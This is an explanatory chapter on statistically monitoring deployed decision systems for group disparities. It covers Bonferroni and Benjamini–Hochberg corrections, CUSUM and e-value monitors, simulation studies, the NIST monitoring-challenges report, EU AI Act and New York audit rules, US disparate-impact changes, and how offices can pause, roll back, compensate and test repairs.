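The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tests, a gap counts only if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 0.25% of the time. This makes false alarms rare but misses many real disparities.

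The *Benjamini–Hochberg* method is less strict. For each test, the office calculates a p-value, which is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if there were no real difference. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With five tests, it compares the smallest with 0.01, the next with 0.02, and so on up to 0.05. It finds the last p-value that is within its limit and reports the gaps for that test and all those before it.

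Suppose the p-values are 0.004, 0.012, 0.028, 0.20 and 0.60. The third is within its limit of 0.03 and the last two exceed theirs, so the office reports the first three gaps. Bonferroni's method would report only the first. Some reported gaps will be false, though on average no more than about 5% of them under the usual assumptions of the office's method. That is acceptable when a report leads only to a closer look at the files.

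The office should choose the groups before it sees the results. Roy and colleagues found their largest gap, 0.70, when they divided patients by both race and insurance. They had not planned to test these combinations, and the smallest groups had 30 to 45 patients, so they did not claim the gap as a finding.

### Why frequent checks raise false alarms

Checking the same two groups every week creates a similar problem. If an office treats both groups alike and runs a separate test at the 5% level each week, it has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

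Adding each week's data to the earlier data does not solve this. The office's estimate becomes more precise, but each weekly check is another chance for random variation to cause a false alarm. Ten evenly spaced checks of a growing dataset raise the overall chance of a false alarm from 5% to about 19%. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) explains that ordinary confidence intervals are valid only at a sample size chosen in advance.

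Weekly tests can also miss a small gap that persists, because each week starts afresh. A *cumulative-sum* monitor, or CUSUM, carries the excess forward:

S = max(0, previous S + gap − allowance)

The allowance is the gap that the organisation will tolerate. The monitor raises an alarm when S passes a set limit. The table shows six weeks with an allowance of 0.03 and a limit of 0.10.

| Week | Gap | Gap minus allowance | S |
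|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | −0.01 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 6 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.11 |

The alarm comes in week 6, although no single week stands out. With 500 people per group each week and selection rates near 50%, even the gaps of 0.06 would have a z-score of only 1.9.

### Choosing the limit

A lower limit catches a disparity sooner but raises more false alarms. In the example, a limit of 0.05 would have raised the alarm in week 4. A limit of 0.20 would have raised it in week 10 if the gap had stayed at 0.06.

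The right limit depends on how many people the system handles. If there is no real gap and selection rates are near 50%, a monitor with the settings in the table will raise a false alarm once in several decades when each group has 500 people a week, but about every four months when each has 100. Staff in an office that copies its limit from a larger office may soon learn to ignore the alarms.

The office must also record the gap's sign, for example by always subtracting B's rate from A's, so that chance differences in opposite directions tend to cancel out. If it records only the gap's size, these differences add up. With 100 people per group, chance alone produces a weekly gap averaging 5.6 percentage points in size, well above the allowance of 3. To catch disparities in both directions, the office can run one monitor for each.

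### Tests that allow constant checking

Some tests limit the chance of a false alarm no matter how often someone checks the data. They work like a bet against the claim that the system treats both groups alike, at odds that would be fair if the claim were true.

Suppose groups A and B have equal numbers of blameless claimants. If the system treats them alike, each wrong flag is equally likely to fall on either group. The office starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it by 1.2 for each wrong flag in B and by 0.8 for each one in A. Without a disparity, the two multipliers average 1, so the expected score stays at 1. A theorem called *Ville's inequality* then guarantees that the chance of the score ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. Statisticians call this kind of score an *e-value*.

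If 60% of wrong flags fall on B, the score will reach 20 after about 150 wrong flags on average. A single one-sided test with a sample size fixed in advance would have an even chance of finding the disparity after about 70. Being able to check the score at any time therefore makes detection somewhat slower.

The delay can be much longer if the disparity starts late, because the score tends to shrink while the system is fair. After 500 evenly divided wrong flags, the score would be about 0.00004. If B then began to receive 60% of wrong flags, it would take about 650 more wrong flags to trigger the alarm. Restarting the score at intervals shortens this delay but creates new chances of a false alarm. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) uses restarts in a monitor for lending models and cites earlier work that applied e-values to fairness.

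No method gives quick answers when the true gap is close to the limit. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) found that results stayed ambiguous near regulatory thresholds, and that equalised odds was harder to test than equal selection rates. An office should therefore decide in advance what it will do if the test is still inconclusive after, say, six months.

### Two evaluations from 2026

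Roy and colleagues tested a cumulative-sum monitor on 48 simulated data streams, covering 16 diseases in each of three simulated populations. The monitor measured the gap in error rates every 1,200 patients. Halfway through each stream, the model began to miss more true cases among patients who were uninsured or had Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. The researchers tried three limits, each a multiple of the stream's normal variation.

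| Limit | Shifts detected | Average delay when detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times normal variation | 41 of 48 | 1.46 periods | 59 |
| 6 times | 40 of 48 | 2.50 periods | 27 |
| 8 times | 38 of 48 | 2.87 periods | 11 |

At the middle setting, the faulty model scored an average of about 3,000 patients before the alarm. The true figure is higher because this average leaves out the eight shifts that the monitor never detected.

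All 27 false alarms at that setting came from one simulated population, and seven of the eight missed shifts came from another. A hospital that tunes its limit on one population may therefore get very different results on another. The experiment used only three populations, all simulated, so it shows that this can happen but not how often. Roy and colleagues recommend no default limit and advise choosing an acceptable rate of false alarms first, then setting the limit with data from the place where the model will run.

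Narla's evaluation used real datasets from fields including criminal justice, lending and education, but simulated the change over time. It covered 21 combinations of a model and a dataset. Narla applied a correction meant to equalise selection rates, then gradually removed 60% of its effect. The monitor added up any gap in selection rates above 0.11 and raised an alarm when the total passed 0.10.

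In nine combinations, the alarm went off within two steps because the correction had never brought the gap below 0.10. In five, it went off seven or eight steps after the simulated change began, and in seven it never went off. In one of those seven, the gap reached about 0.13, but too briefly to trigger the alarm.

These results are weak evidence of how well the monitor would work across fields, because all five later detections came from the same law-school data. At least one early alarm also depended on very small groups. An income model had a gap of 0.373 after the correction, but only 0.078 among groups with at least 30 people. The early alarms are still useful because they reveal corrections that failed from the start.

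Real systems also change in ways that neither simulation included. In *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022) followed a model that predicts suicidal behaviour at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. In its first year, staff had to screen a median of 19 flagged patients to find one true case. The number jumped in February 2021, and the median afterwards was 136. The hospital had extended the tool to a much broader population, and among the original kind of patients the figure was still only 22. An alarm would have correctly detected the change, but to explain it the hospital needed a record of when and where it had started using the tool.

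## Who reports problems, who checks, and what must follow

A monitoring system can flag only changes in the quantities somebody chose to track. Suppose a benefits office starts sending its letters as scanned images, which blind people's screen-reading software cannot process. Some blind claimants miss a deadline, and the office records that they did not reply. The office's charts compare false positive rates by sex and ethnicity, so they do not change, but a phone call from a claimant's sister would reveal the fault.

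The office should treat her call as a sign that a rule in the software may be faulty. An official's slip may affect one person, but software repeats the same mistake in every case the rule covers. If the office only resends her brother's letter, other blind claimants will keep missing deadlines, much as Robodebt continued after a tribunal had rejected its method. A better response is to search for everyone who asked for accessible letters and has missed a deadline since the change.

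Staff can also notice a problem that recurs across cases, which a single claimant cannot. Their reports need to reach someone who can stop the system and is not responsible for its savings target.

Complaints are much worse at revealing disparities. A Black applicant turned down for one of the 82 pymetrics positions with adverse impact knew only their own result, which looked like any other rejection. An organisation therefore needs complaints to discover unexpected kinds of harm and counts by group to find patterns that no individual can see.

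### Less outrage at an algorithm

People may also react less strongly to discrimination when software is responsible. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues report eight studies of reactions to sex discrimination in hiring. The participants included Americans recruited online, a sample chosen to resemble the British population, and employees of Norwegian technology firms.

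In the first study, 240 Americans read a story in which either a human resources specialist or an algorithm discriminated against women when rating CVs from one to five stars. The story was based on Amazon's abandoned screening tool. Participants rated how far prejudice had motivated the decisions. Later studies measured outrage, and participants in the last one also answered questions about the company's legal liability.

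Across the studies, people felt less outrage when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did, and they were less likely to hold the company responsible or legally liable. Bigman and colleagues attribute this to people seldom thinking that software is motivated by prejudice. Companies also got less credit when an algorithm reduced inequality than when employees did.

The researchers preregistered seven of the eight studies, and the variety of participants makes the basic finding more credible. But the participants judged written cases about other people. The studies did not test whether victims of a biased algorithm complain less often, though that is a plausible inference.

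If people are less likely to complain about unfair decisions when software makes them, an organisation that has just automated a decision should not treat fewer complaints as evidence of fairer decisions. As a hypothetical example, suppose recruiters unfairly reject 100 women a year and 10% of them complain. Software then replaces the recruiters and unfairly rejects 150 women a year, of whom 6% complain. Complaints fall from ten to nine, while unfair rejections rise by half.

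### What practitioners told NIST

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has collected practitioners' accounts of why monitoring is difficult. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on three workshops held in April and May 2025 and a review of 87 papers. The workshops had 33, 26 and 157 attendees, or 216 in all, although the total reported in the document is over 250.

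The researchers sorted monitoring into six categories. The examples in the table apply them to the imaginary benefits office.

| Category | What it asks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Share of flagged claims that contain errors |
| Operational | Is the service consistent? | Hours when claimants cannot use the website |
| Human factors | Is the system clear to people, and is its output good? | Whether caseworkers understand a score |
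| Security | Can it resist attack and misuse? | Attempts to alter claims |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws and rules? | Decisions sent without the required reasons |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Eligible people who stop claiming |

Disparities have no category of their own and come up under large-scale impacts, where one participant asked how to tell whether some groups suffer more than their share of adverse events. An office that tracked only one overall figure per category could therefore miss every gap between groups. It would do better to break down the figures by group in all six categories.

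Participants described several barriers to monitoring. They had no agreed standards and were often unsure what to measure. The correct answers needed to check a system's output arrive late, are expensive to obtain or do not exist. Monitoring also requires money, computing power and scarce experts. One participant expected most users to ignore pop-up surveys, which seem a cheap alternative, and only unhappy users to reply.

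Sharing information is difficult too. Public databases, such as the AI Incident Database, let organisations learn from one another's failures, but each has its own criteria, and participants thought that incident monitoring depended too much on news coverage. This makes the databases a poor source on disparities. A single screenshot is enough for a news story about a chatbot praising Hitler, but a five-point gap in selection rates is visible only in data on many decisions.

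Companies have little incentive to fill this gap, since disclosing an incident can expose them to lawsuits. The participants also did not settle who should monitor a system or who should fix the problems found.

Rao and colleagues provide a useful list of obstacles, but they did not measure how common or serious each one is. They worked from notes of what participants said and concentrated on generative AI. They also describe problems without prescribing solutions.

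### What the developer and the user can each see

People disagree over responsibility partly because nobody has all the information. EU law calls the developer of a system the *provider* and the organisation that uses it the *deployer*.

| | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Usually sees | Training data, changes to the model, results across many clients | Local applicants, how staff use the scores, complaints and appeals |
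| Often cannot see | What happened to people after the model scored them | Why scores changed, and whether other clients have the same problem |

A deployer can use its contract with the provider to close some of these gaps. It should ask for notice before any update, results broken down by group for its own cases, and the right to return to an earlier version. In exchange, it can agree to send the provider the complaints it receives and the outcomes of appeals.

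European law will require some cooperation of this kind. A firm that turns somebody else's AI system into a high-risk one, for example by adapting a general chatbot to rank benefit claims, becomes its new provider and takes on the legal duties. The amended rule, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires the original provider to supply technical documents, disclose known failures and allow access for testing, unless it has clearly ruled out high-risk uses. An office that ignored such a restriction would take on a provider's duties without a right to the information it needed to fulfil them.

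### Three ways to let outsiders check

Vadlamani and colleagues compare auditors by how much access they have. A company's own teams have full access, outside researchers can usually study only inputs and outputs, and hired auditors fall somewhere in between. It matters as much who chooses what to test and who can suppress the result.

| | Audit paid for by the vendor | Independent access to data | Tests the owner runs for outsiders |
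|---|---|---|---|
| Who usually chooses the questions | Vendor | Researchers | Outsiders |
| Who handles the records | Auditor, within limits the vendor sets | Researchers | Owner |
| Main weakness | The scope may be too narrow | The owner can refuse | Outsiders must trust the owner's results |
| Example | Study of seven pymetrics models | Study of 4.2 million pymetrics applications | Amsterdam's tests for journalists |

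The company-funded pymetrics study examined the training of seven models, while the independent study counted what happened to applicants, so only the independent study could find adverse impact in use. It is also more trustworthy because pymetrics had agreed not to block its findings. Any organisation that commissions an audit can agree to the same term.

Tests run by the owner may become more important in Europe, because the AI Act allows sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to be used for detecting bias only if no other party has access to it. An auditor could still write the test code, let the owner run it and receive only the totals. To check that the owner ran the code properly, the auditor could add invented records with a known disparity and see whether that disparity appears in the results.

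### The European timetable

The AI Act's main monitoring duty falls on providers of high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring and public benefits. Future of Life Institute's *Chapter IX* defines this monitoring as collecting and reviewing experience of a system in use to identify any need for immediate correction. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 72* adds that, where relevant, monitoring must include the system's interaction with other AI systems. That could cover disparities that arise only when several agents work together. The duty does not cover police forces' sensitive operational data, so a vendor of patrol software might never learn how officers used its forecasts.

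Providers must also report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days of becoming aware of them, or within 10 days if somebody has died. Serious incidents include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination can qualify. But a provider that never compares outcomes across groups may never become aware of a disparity, in which case the deadline never starts.

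The amending law, European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed much of this:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | National authorities gain enforcement powers |
| 2 December 2026 | A ban begins on AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without consent |
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for official guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template |
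| 2 December 2027 | Duties begin for high-risk uses such as hiring and benefits |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties begin for high-risk AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including older ones |

Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes that enforcement can start in practice only once each country has set up its authority. The postponement covers the chapter that defines high-risk systems and sets most of their requirements, but does not mention the separate chapter on monitoring and incident reports. Those duties apply only to high-risk systems, so they will probably have little effect until the definition applies.

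Systems already on the market when the high-risk duties begin are exempt unless their design changes significantly, and so are new copies of the same design. This is a serious weakness because disparities can emerge from a change in applicants alone. A vendor could keep selling an unchanged hiring model to private employers after December 2027 without a duty under the Act to monitor it.

The ban on sexual images is better suited to problems that appear in use. It covers systems built for other purposes if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. Those safeguards must also correct misuse that the provider observes or others report. A company in xAI's position could therefore break the law by ignoring complaints about its image tool.

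The European Commission's AI Office supervises most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Orrick reports that the Office will receive serious-incident reports for the systems it alone supervises. The Office can also inspect premises and order companies to keep data or give access to their systems. Researchers who depend on a vendor's cooperation do not have these powers.

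### New York City's audit law

New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. Employers that use certain automated hiring tools must have an independent auditor test the tools for bias every year. They must also publish a summary of the results and notify applicants. The law does not set a minimum impact ratio, so an employer can comply even if its tool has a low ratio.

Few employers seem to have published anything. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to applicants from 13. The rest were not necessarily breaking the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. When an employer has published nothing, an outsider cannot tell whether it has no such tool or is ignoring the law.

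The city's own checks were also weak. A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller found that the responsible department had reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department relied largely on complaints, but applicants who receive no notice have little reason to suspect that software assessed them.

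### The American federal retreat

*Disparate impact* is the legal term for unequal effects that can be unlawful even if the employer did not intend them. JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026) traces the principle to a 1971 Supreme Court decision. Congress later wrote the principle into law. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate impact cases lower priority.

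The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion of 9 June 2026 went further. According to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution*, an employer need only show that a selection method is reasonable, is useful or helps serve a valid business purpose. Anyone who challenges the method must prove that it caused the unequal outcome and identify an equally effective alternative with less unequal results.

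A rejected applicant could hardly do that for a hiring model they cannot examine. Obermeyer and colleagues produced such evidence about the health-care algorithm by training alternative models, but they had the records of nearly 50,000 patients.

On 30 June, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) also rescinded two documents that were nearly 40 years old, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026). In October it voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on screening applicants with criminal histories (Colvin, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*, 2026).

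Employers would be unwise to stop checking because of this opinion. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* notes that the opinion is not a court ruling and binds only the EEOC.

The retreat still weakens the incentive to monitor. Charlotte Burrows, who chaired the EEOC from 2021 to 2025, makes this argument in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026). She regards disparate-impact law as one of the few legal reasons for employers to check that hiring software measures what a job requires. She is defending her own agency's former policy, but the point is sound. Employers need a reason to look for disparities, because they have to pay for the work and may create evidence that can be used against them.

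### Deciding in advance when to stop

Managers who discover a fault in a system they depend on will be tempted to wait for more evidence. Participants in the NIST workshops wanted thresholds that trigger corrective action, and complained that organisations often had no plan for responding to an anomaly. The table gives example criteria for the benefits office.

| Response | When to use it | What the office must have ready |
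|---|---|---|
| Pause: staff decide without the model | Nobody has explained an alarm within five working days, or one case reveals an unlawful rule | Enough trained staff |
| Roll back: return to the previous version | The problem began with an update | A stored copy of the old version and its settings |
| Withdraw: stop using the system | Two repairs have failed, or the system's purpose is unlawful | A contract the office can end |

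A pause should require the least evidence because it is the easiest step to reverse. One named person should be able to order a pause without asking the managers who proposed the system.

Preparation matters as much as the criteria. An office that has dismissed its caseworkers cannot pause its AI system, and OpenAI could restore the earlier GPT-4o within about a day only because it still had that version. Rolling back may not fix the problem, because the population may have changed since the old version last worked well, and the faulty version's decisions may remain in the data for the next round of training. Withdrawing a system returns decisions to people who may have their own biases, as it did in Amsterdam.

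### Finding and compensating the people affected

Stopping a system does not help the people it has already harmed. To find them, the office needs a record of each person's data, the model version used, the score it gave and the final decision. Weekly totals by group are enough to detect a disparity, but they don't show which people were affected.

Suppose a faulty version flagged 900 people in two months. The office reruns the same applications through the previous version, which flags 620 of the same people. The other 280 were investigated because of the update, so the office should reopen their cases first. It should not wait for them to appeal, since most will not know about the fault. It should also recheck a sample of the 620, because a fault in both versions would not show up in the comparison.

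If the office used sensitive data under the AI Act's permission, it must delete the data once it has corrected the bias. It should therefore plan how to find affected people before it declares the correction complete.

Someone wrongly made to repay a benefit should get the money back, along with any resulting costs, such as overdraft charges. Compensation is harder in hiring, where people lose a chance at a job rather than a known sum. Burrows describes a 2021 case in which the EEOC won relief for women refused work as truck drivers solely because of a test that the company could not link to the job. In a case like that, the employer can list the people who failed the test.

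A biased model rarely leaves such a clear list of who was harmed. The pymetrics researchers could estimate how many more applications from Black applicants would have succeeded without adverse impact, but not which ones. If 100 people were rejected and 20 of them should have passed, an employer could compensate each person for a lost 20% chance of passing. It could also rescore all 100 with a corrected model and invite those who pass to apply. People who still want the job would probably value the invitation more than the payment, but it is worth nothing if the employer has no vacancies.

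### Monitoring the repair

Vadlamani and colleagues point out that developers must often fix live systems faster than they can retrain the whole model. They may instead move a threshold, add a filter or edit the instructions. Each change produces a different system, so earlier test results no longer apply. The fix can also shift the harm to a group that nobody was monitoring.

A repair that does nothing can look successful if it is ordered after an unusually bad week. Suppose the true gap between two groups is always 4 percentage points, but chance makes the weekly figure vary with a standard deviation of 3 points. The office orders a repair whenever the gap passes 10 points, which will happen by chance about once every ten months. The next week's gap will average 4 points even if the repair did nothing, and managers may believe they have cut the gap by more than half.

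A better test is to run the old and repaired versions on the same new claims for several weeks, while acting only on the repaired version's results. Because the claims are the same, any difference in who is flagged comes from the repair, not from luck or a change in claimants. The office can then investigate a random sample of the claims that only one version flagged, including those flagged only by the old version, to see whether the repair has removed mistakes or only shifted them to other people.
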